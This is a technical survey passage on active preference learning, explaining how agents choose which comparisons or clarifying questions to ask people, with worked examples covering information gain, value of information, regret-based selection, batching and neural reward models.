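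Participants rated the information gain questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs that they could not tell apart, but this difference was statistically significant only for the two simulated tasks, driving and tossing, and not for the robot arm. On the simulated tasks, participants also compared the behaviour that the system had learned under each rule, and preferred the behaviour learned with information gain (p < 0.05).

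The study showed that information gain beat volume removal with real people, but it did not include questions chosen at random, so it gives only indirect evidence that information gain beats random selection. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) reports the same experiments as part of a longer article, so the two papers are not independent confirmations. The article also cites later research that found easy questions can give people the wrong idea of what a robot has learned.

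### Letting people say "about equal"

A person who can't tell two options apart can say so if the agent offers a third answer. Bıyık and colleagues extend the response model with a number δ, the smallest difference that the person notices:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + r(B) − r(A)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

With δ = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With δ = 1, a person choosing between two equally good options says "about equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. If one option is 4 units better, the person picks it 95% of the time, says "about equal" 4% of the time, and picks the worse one less than 1% of the time. Without the third answer, the person would pick the worse one 1.8% of the time.

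In the simulations, the extra "about equal" answer reduced the number of mistakes and sped up learning under both rules. Identical options were no longer the best-scoring query under volume removal, but the agent still learned faster with information gain. To test whether the benefit came only from avoiding mistakes, the researchers ran a version that discarded every "about equal" answer. The agent then learned more slowly on three of the four tasks, so the answer itself is informative. If someone finds a fast motion and a slow one about equally good, for example, speed probably doesn't matter much to them, or something else about the motions makes up for it.

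People differ in how small a difference they notice. In another test, the simulated people had values of δ between 0 and 2, and the agent had to estimate δ along with the weights. It learned more slowly than an agent that knew δ, but faster than one that forced people to choose.

### Demonstrations before comparisons

People can often show a robot roughly what they want before it asks them anything. In their 2020 article, Bıyık and colleagues prove that an agent using information gain should collect such demonstrations first. They argue that a demonstration contains the same information whenever the person gives it, because the person doesn't adapt it to the agent's questions. But the agent can adapt its questions to a demonstration it has already seen, skipping whatever the demonstration made clear. If it asks first, it may ask questions that the demonstration would have answered.

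The argument is sound for a single question. For a series, the proof also assumes that choosing the best question at each step produces a series at least as good as the one the agent would have asked without the demonstration. The article itself says that information gain does not guarantee this. In simulations with one demonstration and up to 15 comparisons, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) adds that the combination works only if the person's reward function stays the same over time and the answers come from a single reward function, which would exclude data pooled from people who want different things.

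Having a demonstration at all mattered much more than the order. With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, the agent learned as much as from about 30 comparisons alone in simulated driving, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 with a simulated robot arm. The agent chose its comparisons by volume removal, and the demonstrations came from a planning program with access to the true reward function, so they were better than most people's would be. Even so, three demonstrations led to slower learning than one on the robot arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce. Poor ones made the agent confident in the wrong weights, so it needed more answers to correct them.

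Fifteen people also trained a real robot arm in two ways, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They thought the robot did the task better after the mixed training and preferred that system for future use. With demonstrations alone, the robot sometimes gave so much weight to avoiding an obstacle that it didn't reach for its goal. But people did not find the mixed system easier to use, and several complained about the wait of about 45 seconds while the program generated each comparison.

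### Computing the score

The agent computes these averages over a sample of reward functions drawn from its belief. Sadigh's and Bıyık's programs draw the sample with the Metropolis algorithm, a random walk through the possible weights that spends more time on weights the belief makes more probable. For each query, the agent calculates the probability of each answer under each sampled reward function.

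Suppose that three sampled reward functions give option A probabilities of 90%, 80% and 10%. The average probability is 60%, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The three probabilities have entropies of 0.47, 0.72 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.55. The estimated gain is 0.97 − 0.55 = 0.42 bits. An older method, query by committee, would count two votes for A and one for B. The count would be the same if the probabilities were 51%, 51% and 49%, and Houlsby and colleagues found that the method therefore failed on noisy data in much the same way as uncertainty sampling.

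Calculating the gain from the answers also saves a lot of work. The original definition would require the agent to consider each possible answer to each query, update its belief, and measure how uncertain the new belief was. With 500,000 candidate comparisons and two possible answers to each, that means a million updates before every question. With the formula above, the agent updates its belief once and then does arithmetic on probabilities. A sample of 100 reward functions and 500,000 comparisons requires 50 million probabilities, each of which takes only a few operations.

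The reward function doesn't have to be linear. Houlsby and colleagues apply the formula to Gaussian processes, which represent a belief over smooth functions without a fixed list of weights. They treat a comparison as a yes-or-no question about the difference between two scores, and approximate both halves of the formula with short expressions instead of sampling. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) uses the same formula to select questions about how a decision-maker trades off competing goals. A large neural network is harder to handle because it doesn't come with a belief to sample from, so the agent has to approximate the network's uncertainty in some other way.

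### Choosing one question at a time

All these rules are greedy, meaning the agent picks the best next question without planning the ones after it. Planning the best series would require considering every possible answer to every possible question, then every follow-up to each answer. This problem is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

Greedy choices can still come close to the best plan if returns diminish, a property called submodularity. In the drafts example, the first question about a pair 4 units apart is worth 0.87 bits, but a second question like it is worth only 0.09 because the assistant already has a good idea of the answer. When returns always diminish, a greedy agent can't lose much by overlooking questions that are valuable only in combination.

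Sadigh and colleagues used this property to prove that a greedy agent needs at most about three times as many questions as the best possible strategy to remove 95% as much volume. However, this result concerns only the volume removed, and an agent can also remove plenty of volume by showing people identical options, which teaches it nothing about their preferences.

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues claimed a similar guarantee for information gain, but in their 2020 article they wrote that there isn't one. Returns diminish on average, but for an agent that adapts to the answers, the guarantee requires returns to diminish whatever the person says. Suppose the user picks the long draft first and the short one second. The belief goes from 98% back to 50%, and the value of asking again rises from 0.09 bits to 0.87. Greedy selection by information gain still performed well in the simulations, but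 the theorem isn't a reason to trust it.

### Asking in batches

Choosing each question separately makes people wait. According to *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), after each answer the agent must draw a new sample and solve a new optimization problem before it can show the next pair. If it selects ten questions at once, it does this work once for all ten. Batches are even more useful for large neural networks, which take a long time to retrain.

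*BatchBALD* (2019) describes the usual way to fill a batch using information gain, which is to score every query separately and take the highest scorers. This amounts to adding up the individual scores, even though high-scoring queries are often similar and their answers then repeat the same information.

Suppose the assistant also wants to know whether its user prefers a formal or a casual tone. It has one pair of drafts that differ only in tone, by 3 units, and several pairs that differ only in length, by 4 units. A question about tone would provide 0.72 bits, and each question about length would provide 0.87 on its own. If the assistant can ask two questions, the two with the highest scores are both about length, and their scores add up to 1.74 bits. But there is only 1 bit to learn about length, and the two answers together would provide 0.96. One question about length and one about tone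 would provide 1.59.

The agent could avoid this mistake by calculating the information gain of whole batches. That quickly becomes impractical, because ten questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and there are far too many possible batches to check. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) uses a cheaper way to combine the value of queries with their variety. A determinantal point process is a probability distribution over sets of items that favours sets whose members differ. For two queries with scores s₁ and s₂ and a similarity c between 0 and 1, the probability of selecting the pair is proportional to

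s₁² × s₂² × (1 − c²)

If the queries are identical, c is 1 and the probability is zero, however high their scores. In the example, two identical questions about length get 0, while a question about length and one about tone, which have a similarity of 0, get 0.87² × 0.72² ≈ 0.39. Larger batches use the determinant of a matrix of scores and similarities instead of this formula. The designer must tune a setting in the method, and the paper tunes it on 100 simulated reward functions before testing the method on another 100. A designer could do the same before asking any real person a question.

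Even a varied batch loses some of the advantage of active learning. The saving in the chair example came from using each answer to choose the next price, which the agent can't do within a batch. Whether this matters depends on whether the person spends most of their time answering or waiting.

### Constructing questions that people can answer reliably

The robot experiments of 2019 and 2020 used the standard response model, in which people become more reliable as the difference between two scores grows. An agent using that model will therefore favour pairs with very different scores. If the assistant could write drafts that were 8 units apart, it would expect 0.996 bits from the user's answer, compared with 0.87 for drafts 4 units apart. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue that people also become unreliable when the options are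 too different, because they have no common basis for comparing them.

Like Jamieson and Nowak, they represent the person's ideal and the options as points on a map. If D_A and D_B are the squared distances from the ideal to options A and B, their response model is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)), where f = (D_B − D_A) / (σ × √(D_A² + D_B²))

The number σ sets how noisy the answers are. The denominator grows as the options get further from the ideal, so a difference large enough to settle the choice between two good options has less effect on the choice between two bad ones.

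Suppose a user's ideal answer is 1,200 words long. The table gives the probability that the user picks the better of two drafts under each model. Distances are in hundreds of words, the new model has a noise setting of σ = 0.25, and the standard model has a scale of 1.

| Lengths of the two drafts | Standard model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,090 and 1,110 words | 60% | 75% |
| 1,000 and 1,200 words | 98% | 98% |
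| 100 and 2,100 words | almost 100% | 75% |

The standard model predicts that the user will almost certainly prefer 2,100 words to 100. In the new model, the choice is much less predictable because both drafts are so far from the ideal. An agent that uses the new model to maximise information gain will therefore look for pairs of drafts that are neither too similar nor too different. The selection rule hasn't changed, and designers can use the new response model with other rules too.

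The method, Info-Synth, constructs such a pair directly instead of scoring a pool of candidates. It places the two options at equal distances on opposite sides of the agent's best estimate of the person's ideal. The agent then expects each answer with a 50% chance, which maximises its half of the formula. To reduce the person's uncertainty, Info-Synth varies the options along the direction where the agent's belief is most spread out, then searches for the best distance between them. For example, an assistant that is fairly sure about tone but unsure about length would write two drafts in the same tone, one longer than its best estimate and one shorter. Info-Synth optimises the two halves in turn, which is fast but doesn't guarantee the best total.

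Sometimes the agent has to choose from a pool of existing options. Replacing each ideal option with its nearest neighbour in the pool can spoil the question. For example, if the nearest long draft is also more formal, the answer will reflect preferences about both length and tone. Nadagouda and colleagues use a quick calculation to find the existing pairs that would lose the least information compared with the ideal pair, then calculate the exact gain only for those. In a synthetic test with 500 items, a nearest-neighbour method did as well as theirs. With 100 items, it stopped improving after a while, whereas their method matched a full search of the pool and took less time.

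When Info-Synth could construct its own queries, it learned faster on synthetic data than an agent that constructed pairs at random. When answers were noisy, it also beat an earlier method of constructing queries, although that method was designed for a different response model. The two were about equal when there was little noise. When tuning the controller of a simulated wheeled robot, Info-Synth produced the smallest errors in following a path, but a search over a pool of candidates came close in some tests.

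The test closest to language models used people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Each summary was a point in a 128-dimensional space, and the agent could only ask about existing pairs. The shortcut predicted preferences about as accurately as a full search and chose each question much faster, but the test covered only one randomly chosen user from the dataset. The argument that people become unreliable when options are very different rests mainly on intuition. These tests compare ways of choosing questions more than they test that assumption.

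## When is a question worth asking at all?

An agent can learn a lot about a person's reward function from an answer and still do what it would have done without asking. Suppose an agent is booking a flight that has only middle seats left, and it doesn't know whether its user prefers the window or the aisle. If both are equally likely, the answer would provide one bit of information, but the user will sit in the middle either way. To decide whether to ask, the agent has to estimate how much the answer would improve what it does next.

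### Value of information

The value of information is the improvement that the agent expects in its next decision if it asks first:

value of information = E[best expected payoff after the answer] − best expected payoff now

E is the average over the answers the person might give. The idea comes from decision analysis, where Ronald Howard described it in 1966.

Suppose a user wants either A or B. The agent gets a payoff of 1 for delivering the right one and 0 for the wrong one, and it is 60% sure that the user wants A. If it acts now, it delivers A, and its expected payoff is 0.6. If the user always answers correctly, asking first raises the expected payoff to 1, so the question is worth 0.4.

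If the answer is right only 80% of the time, the agent should still follow it. After hearing "A" it would be 86% sure of A, and after hearing "B" it would be 73% sure of B. It would deliver the right option 80% of the time, so the question is worth 0.2.

If the agent is 95% sure that the user wants A, acting now is worth 0.95, and even a perfect answer adds only 0.05. If the time and attention the user spends answering reduce the value by 0.1, the agent should act without asking. An answer that is right 80% of the time adds nothing, because the agent would still be 83% sure of A if the user said "B", so it would deliver A either way.

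| Belief that the user wants A | Value of a perfect answer | Value of an answer that is right 80% of the time | Information gain from that 80% answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.27 bits |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.18 bits |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.06 bits |

The information gain in the last column shrinks but never reaches zero, so an agent that asks whenever it can learn something would keep asking long after the answers stopped affecting its choice.

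A question's expected value, before subtracting the cost of asking, can't be negative for an agent that updates correctly and always picks the best action. The agent could ignore the answer and deliver A anyway, which would leave its expected payoff at 0.6. It gains whenever some answer would make it switch. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They also show that the value of information equals the information gain if the agent's payoff is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the person's true intention. Information gain is therefore the right measure for an agent whose only job is to report an accurate belief.

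The value of a question also depends on how many decisions the answer will affect. If an agent is 95% sure of a preference, a perfect answer is worth 0.05 for one task. If the same preference applies to ten such tasks, the answer is worth 0.5, so asking is worthwhile even if it reduces the total reward by 0.1. An agent that doesn't know its future tasks has a reason to learn about the reward function in general. It can't calculate how much an answer will improve decisions it can't foresee, so information gain can be a sensible substitute.

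### Asking about the most costly mistake

Different reward functions often lead to the same behaviour. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, drew 3,000 random sets of reward weights for a simulated car. The errors in the weights varied smoothly, but the errors in the resulting manoeuvres clustered around a few values. An agent that tries to learn the exact weights may therefore ask about differences that don't affect how the car drives.

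Their selection rule uses regret, the reward lost by acting on the wrong weights. If a passenger's ideal manoeuvre scores 10 by the passenger's own weights and the car performs one that scores 7, the regret is 30%. The agent finds the best behaviour for each candidate set of weights, then looks for two candidates that are both plausible and would be costly to confuse:

score = P(w₁) × P(w₂) × (regret if w₁ is wrong and w₂ is right + regret if w₂ is wrong and w₁ is right)

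Suppose the agent gives three candidates probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Confusing the first two would lose 2% of the reward either way, so that pair scores 0.4 × 0.4 × (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.0064. Confusing the first and third would lose 30% either way, so that pair scores 0.4 × 0.2 × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.048. The agent therefore shows the person the best behaviours for the first and third candidates, even though the third is less likely than the second.

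Wilde and colleagues compared this rule with Bıyık's information gain method in simulations of ten questions, each repeated 200 times. In a driving task with four features, information gain found more accurate weights, but the two methods produced equally good driving overall. When the researchers added features, information gain improved little after the sixth question and ended with a median error of about 5%. With maximum regret, three quarters of the runs had almost no error by the eighth question.

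The contrast was sharpest for a mobile robot that had to learn how its user felt about travel time and 18 areas of a building. Maximum regret and information gain estimated the 19 weights equally badly. But with maximum regret, the robot found the best path in nearly every run after five questions, while with information gain its average error was still about 15% after eight.

The maximum regret questions were also easier to answer in the driving task, because the rule tends to pick pairs that differ a lot in value. The simulated people gave the right answer 94% of the time, compared with 84% for information gain questions. No real people took part, and Wilde and colleagues call for a user study.

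A rule that focuses on behaviour in one task may leave the agent unprepared for the next. In the four-feature driving task, the error in the learned manoeuvre had a correlation of 0.92 with the error in new traffic situations, compared with 0.28 for the error in the weights. For the mobile robot, neither error predicted how well it would do on new routes, because a path through one part of the building provides little information about the user's preferences for the rest.

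Maximum regret measures how bad a mistake could be. Unlike value of information, it doesn't account for how much an answer would improve the agent's choice or the burden of asking. The agent therefore needs a separate rule for when to stop asking questions.

### Does the confidence interval include zero?

Statisticians have long had criteria for choosing measurements, and researchers have adapted two of them to preference data. Both start from the region of weights that remain plausible given the answers so far, which is an ellipsoid when there are several weights. D-optimal design chooses questions that make the volume of this region as small as possible. G-optimal design chooses questions that minimise the variance of the agent's least certain prediction over all the pairs.

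Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that both criteria depend only on the width of the agent's confidence intervals. Suppose an agent has to predict which response a person prefers in each of many pairs. For one pair, the confidence interval for the difference in score runs from 2 to 6. For another, it runs from −0.5 to 1. The first interval is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the agent already knows which response is better. The second interval includes zero, so the agent should ask about that pair instead.

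They turn this into a design objective. The agent decides what share of its questions to spend on each pair, and chooses the shares that minimise:

the largest value, over all pairs, of (uncertainty about the pair's score difference) / |the pair's true score difference|

G-optimal design has essentially the same objective but doesn't divide by the score difference. With that division, a pair 2 units apart is allowed 20 times as much uncertainty as a pair 0.1 units apart.

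The agent doesn't know the true differences, so Zhao and Jun's algorithm estimates them in rounds. It starts with a G-optimal set of questions. In each later round, it uses the latest estimates to decide which pairs to ask about, then sets aside every pair whose estimated difference is clearly above a threshold. The threshold halves each round, so the algorithm concentrates on closer and closer pairs. At the end, it asks all the questions from these rounds again and fits the final model to the new answers. This adds many questions, but it is needed because the confidence bound behind the guarantee doesn't apply when earlier answers have influenced the choice of questions.

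Zhao and Jun prove that, with a probability the designer sets in advance, the final model correctly predicts the preferred response for every pair. The main term in their upper bound on the number of answers needed depends on how hard the particular set of pairs is, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. They also prove a lower bound for any method that offers the same guarantee. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor that grows with the largest score difference and is about 7 when that difference is 4 units. The proofs assume that a linear reward function fits the person exactly and that no pair is tied.

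A simpler greedy version asks about the pair with the most remaining uncertainty:

remaining uncertainty = half the width of the interval − |estimated score difference|

For the interval from −0.5 to 1, this is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. For the interval from 2 to 6, it is 2 − 4 = −2, so the agent does not ask about that pair.

Zhao and Jun give an example in which this saves many answers. There are d unrelated pairs of options. The options in each pair differ by 1 unit, except in one pair, where they differ by ε. A greedy G-optimal method divides its questions almost evenly among the pairs, so it asks about every pair roughly as often as the hardest one requires. It needs on the order of d/ε² answers, while their greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

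However, about half of those 200 answers go to the pair where a mistake would matter least. The objective counts a wrong prediction about two nearly equal responses as heavily as one about two very different responses, which makes sense if the goal is to rank every pair correctly. An agent meant to serve the person well would often leave the close pair unresolved, since the person would be about equally happy with either response. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the language model that developers train with it.

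They tested the greedy version on Anthropic's dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless responses, training only a linear reward function on top of a language model's features. The learner selected 50 pairs at a time and then saw the stored human judgments for those pairs. On average over 50 runs, the greedy version predicted preferences more accurately than random selection, D-optimal design, uncertainty sampling and two other methods. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up.

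The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. They evaluated the choices with two larger reward models, and the greedy rule did better than all five alternatives, though its advantage over D-optimal design was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

A test on artificial data with 100 pairs showed why the width of the interval still matters. Uncertainty sampling concentrated its questions on 40 close pairs that all gave information about nearly the same combination of weights. It learned little about the other weights, which left many of the easy pairs unsettled. A practical version of the full algorithm, which reused all its answers, settled more pairs than any of the five alternatives after both 10,048 and 20,000 answers.

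### What a question costs

An agent can compare the value of information directly with the burden of asking, because both can be expressed as payoff. Information gain is measured in bits, so a designer who uses it to decide when to stop must choose how many bits justify a minute of the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues included a stopping rule of this kind in their 2019 method, and the robot stops once further questions become redundant or too burdensome.

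Costs also differ between kinds of question. Guiding a robot arm through a whole motion takes more effort than saying whether one motion was good enough. Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues (2022), in *INQUIRE*, let a robot choose among four requests: a demonstration, a correction to a motion it has just shown, a comparison of two motions, or a yes-or-no rating of one. The robot finds the most informative request of each kind, then picks the one with the highest value of:

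information gain / log(cost)

The researchers set the costs at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a rating. The logarithm makes these differences much smaller. A demonstration costs four times as much as a rating, but it needs to provide only about 1.9 times as much information to be chosen over it.

With equal costs, the robot first asked for a demonstration in three of the four simulated tasks, then asked mostly for comparisons. It arrived on its own at the order that Bıyık and colleagues recommend. In the other task, which didn't allow demonstrations, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. With the unequal costs, it asked for more yes-or-no ratings, sometimes from the start and sometimes later.

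Choosing the kind of request helped most when the robot had to ask all 20 questions from the same starting position. A second demonstration from there would be nearly identical to the first, so a robot that could ask only for demonstrations learned little after the first one. INQUIRE learned better than methods that used a single kind of request, and better than one that always collected three demonstrations before asking for comparisons. A program played the teacher in every test, and the researchers chose the effort values as an illustration rather than measuring people's effort. INQUIRE decides only what to ask for next. It uses information gain throughout, so it doesn't check whether the answer would change what the robot does.

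### Asking or acting

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR, a system that calculates the value of asking a question in an ordinary conversation. In their question-answering tests, a language model writes five guesses about what the user means and rates how well each fits the conversation. It proposes five clarifying questions and predicts how a user with each intention would answer them. For each predicted answer, it updates its guesses, drafts a response and estimates how well the response would satisfy the user. The system asks the best question only if the expected satisfaction, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than it would be if the system responded immediately.

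The penalty depends on how much the user has to read and write. In one typical setting, there is no penalty for reading up to 100 words and writing up to 50 per message. Beyond those limits, the penalty rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit.

The researchers compared REVOIR with a version that maximised information gain but was otherwise the same. On ambiguous factual questions, using the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR reached its best correctness score, 0.55 out of 1, after an average of 5.6 questions. The information gain version asked up to 9 questions and stayed below 0.54. It kept asking because its uncertainty was still falling, although its answers had stopped improving.

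In a second test, a simulated household assistant had to cook meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied about half of these preferences, almost the same share as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. When REVOIR also had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59%. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Language models played the users in both tests, so the results show that the calculation works when people behave roughly as the system expects.

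Acting can also be a way to ask. If the agent is 60% sure the user wants A and delivers it, a user who wanted B can say so, and the agent can then deliver B. Suppose the right result is worth 1 to the user, asking first subtracts 0.1, and a correction subtracts 0.15. Asking first is then worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Acting first is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.94, because the user has to make a correction only 40% of the time. In this example, the agent should act first as long as a correction subtracts less than 0.25. It should ask first if a mistake would be hard to undo, such as deleting the wrong files.

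REVOIR accounts for the possibility that a user will correct a wrong answer. When the simulated users could do this, the version using Llama-3.1-8B asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. The total rose for every other method in the comparison. At its best, the information gain version gave slightly more correct answers than REVOIR (0.58 against 0.57), but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR.

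### Postponing a question

An agent can delay a question until it needs the answer, instead of asking at the start or never asking. Suppose a robot is making soup and doesn't know whether its user likes chilli. Every version of the soup needs chopped onions and hot stock, so the robot can start on those. When it opens the cupboard, it may find that there is no chilli, and then it doesn't need to ask. If the chance of that is 50% and each question carries a penalty of 0.1, the robot's penalty is always 0.1 if it asks at the start but 0.05 on average if it waits, and the soup is just as good.

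A system that first learns a reward function and then acts on it has to ask all its questions before the task begins. On the podcast TalkRL, Rohin Shah described such a system as having a separate module for working out what people want. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), on which Shah was first author, argues instead for a single agent that learns and acts at the same time. The person is part of the agent's environment, and asking is one of the agent's possible actions, so it can plan to ask later, and only if the answer matters. Shah said that the model came from earlier work, including the CIRL game, and that the paper was meant to explain its advantages. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites Shah and colleagues for the same benefit, that the assistant reduces the uncertainty that affects its decisions.

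Waiting is free only until the agent does something that depends on the answer. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as a limit on the value of an answer that arrives at time t:

value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If that share is half, the answer can be worth at most half as much as it was at the start, since the model assumes the agent can't undo those actions.

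Researchers tested the idea by removing information from tasks given to language model agents, then supplying it at a fixed point partway through. In one set of tasks, which required a series of software tools, agents that never received the missing information about the goal had a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. That chance rose to 78% if the information arrived a tenth of the way through the task, but only to 50% if it arrived at three tenths. By seven tenths, the information no longer helped.

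Information about which data to use kept its value for longer, probably because the agents could find out some of it themselves. The success rate was 33% without this information, 46% when it arrived a tenth of the way through the task, 36% when it arrived halfway through, and 25% when it arrived nine tenths of the way through. In software repair tasks, information about a missing constraint raised the success rate from 56% to 68% even at nine tenths. Some of these groups of tasks were very small, so the exact percentages matter less than the difference between kinds of information.

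The same researchers let three models from late 2025 decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When the models did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the task, which was much too late for information about the goal.

### Looking one question ahead

REVOIR estimates a question's value by assuming that the agent will act as soon as it gets the answer. This one-step lookahead can undervalue a question that is useful only in combination with another.

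Suppose an agent is ordering dinner. A plain dish would be acceptable to the user and is worth 0.6. The restaurant also has four special dishes, which are either mild or hot and either meat or vegetarian. The user would love one of them, worth 1, and dislike the other three, worth 0. Each of the four is equally likely to be the one the user would love, so the agent's best choice without asking is the plain dish.

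If the agent asks only about spice, two special dishes remain. Picking one of them has an expected payoff of 0.5, less than the plain dish's 0.6, so the agent would order the plain dish whatever the answer. The same is true if it asks only about meat. One-step lookahead therefore gives each question a value of zero, and the agent orders the plain dish without asking. But the two answers together would identify the right dish and raise the payoff to 1. Even if each question reduces the payoff by 0.1, asking both yields 0.8. Scoring by information gain would give the first question a positive value, since its answer provides a full bit.

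One-step lookahead can also make an agent ask too early. The agent compares asking now with acting now, but doesn't consider doing some of the work first and asking later. In the soup example, it could decide that the chilli question was worth asking and ask it immediately, before checking the cupboard.

Planning future questions and actions together would avoid both mistakes, but it is as impractical here as it is for information gain. With five candidate questions and five imagined answers to each, REVOIR must evaluate 25 cases. Looking two questions ahead would make 625 cases, and three would make 15,625. Each case needs several calls to a language model. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) write in *AssistanceZero* that researchers had explored games like CIRL only in simple settings, partly because planning in them is intractable. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list better multi-step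 estimates as future work.

In a small case like the dinner order, the agent can avoid the problem by also scoring each pair of questions as if it were one question. Five candidate questions make only ten pairs. The pair about spice and meat would raise the payoff by 0.4 at a cost of 0.2, so the agent would ask both.

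## Does choosing the comparisons help when training neural networks?

Every selection rule described so far needs a belief about the reward function. A neural reward model has thousands to billions of weights, and ordinary training produces only one setting of them. The trained network will score any response or motion, including kinds it has never seen, but the score alone doesn't show how reliable it is. The agent therefore has to estimate how uncertain the scores are before it can choose its questions.

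### Estimating what a network doesn't know

One way to choose comparisons is to train several networks and ask people about the pairs on which their predictions differ. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, usually trained three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the same answers. Such networks tend to disagree only where the answers leave room for different predictions. Their program drew ten times as many pairs of video clips as it needed, then showed people the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. Like information gain, this rule skips pairs whose two clips get about the same score from every network.

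Training several copies of a large language model would take too much compute. Melikidze and colleagues use a less demanding design based on epistemic neural networks, a framework for estimating the uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. A large network with fixed weights converts each response into features once, and several small networks each convert those features into a score. The average of the scores is the predicted reward, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. Scores of 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8 have the same average as scores of 5, 2 and −1, but the second prediction is much less certain because the scores are further apart.

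Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, do without an ensemble. They treat everything below the network's last layer as a fixed set of features, which leaves a linear reward function. Statisticians already had a measure of how much one comparison reveals about the weights of such a function, called Fisher information. With one feature, it is:

information = (difference in the feature)² × p × (1 − p)

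Here p is the current model's estimate of the probability that the person picks the first option. With many features, each comparison contributes a matrix, and the D-optimal rule is to choose the set of comparisons whose summed matrix has the largest determinant. Ten versions of the same question would add little to the determinant, so the rule favours varied comparisons. The calculation is fast, but it ignores uncertainty about the features, which change whenever the network retrains.

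*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes a program that holds a belief about the whole network, but only along a limited number of directions. The reward model is small, yet its middle layer alone has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. A bell-curve belief over those weights would need a table of about 16.8 million numbers to record how they vary together. The program first trains the network briefly on eight comparisons, saving 200 snapshots of the weights as it goes. It then finds the 200 directions in which the snapshots vary most and represents its belief as a bell curve over positions along them, which needs a table of only 40,000 numbers.

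After each answer, the program updates the belief with an extended Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The filter approximates a curved relationship by a straight line near the current estimate, so the program can process the newest answer without retraining on the old ones. To score a question, the program draws 100 networks from the belief and uses their predictions to calculate the information gain.

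### Simulated robots and video games

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. People watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and took three to five seconds, on average, to answer each query. With 700 human answers per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as ones trained on the true reward function. The method also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 answers given in less than an hour.

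The researchers removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which mattered, with a program answering the queries according to the true reward. Choosing clips at random instead of by disagreement improved the results in some tasks. The researchers called their uncertainty estimate crude and wrote that it would be better to choose queries by their value of information.

Random selection still drew its clips from the agent's latest behaviour. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the results were much worse. In Pong, the reward model sometimes learned to penalise losing points but not to reward scoring them, so the agent kept up endless rallies. Training required new comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed, but selecting the most uncertain ones was often unnecessary.

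Researchers nevertheless kept using ensembles for active learning. Zhou and Biyik say the main tools for choosing questions with neural reward models are ensembles and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network to imitate several networks. Random selection also remained common. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) call it standard in preference-based reinforcement learning and use it by default. Their system learns a separate reward model for each of several people who want different things, such as a fast gait and an energy-efficient one.

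An experiment compared two versions of LEMUR on a simulated running robot with two scripted teachers. One version picked pairs at random. The other drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and picked the ones with the most uncertain predictions. Selecting by uncertainty consistently gave a higher return, but only by a small margin.

Clip length mattered more. With 300 queries per teacher, the researchers compared clips of 1, 35 and 50 time steps. Agents trained on the shorter clips learned faster at first but soon levelled off, while the agent trained on 50-step clips kept improving. A longer clip gives the reward model more behaviour to learn from. However, people take longer to judge 50 steps than one, unlike a scripted teacher. Christiano and colleagues had found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less so per frame. People needed some time just to understand what was happening,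 and beyond that their time grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. They therefore recommended clips just long enough to make that initial effort worthwhile.

LEMUR also drew from a varied pool of clips, which the agent collected by seeking out unfamiliar states before it asked any questions. Random selection from such a pool already covers many kinds of behaviour, so a selection rule can improve on it less.

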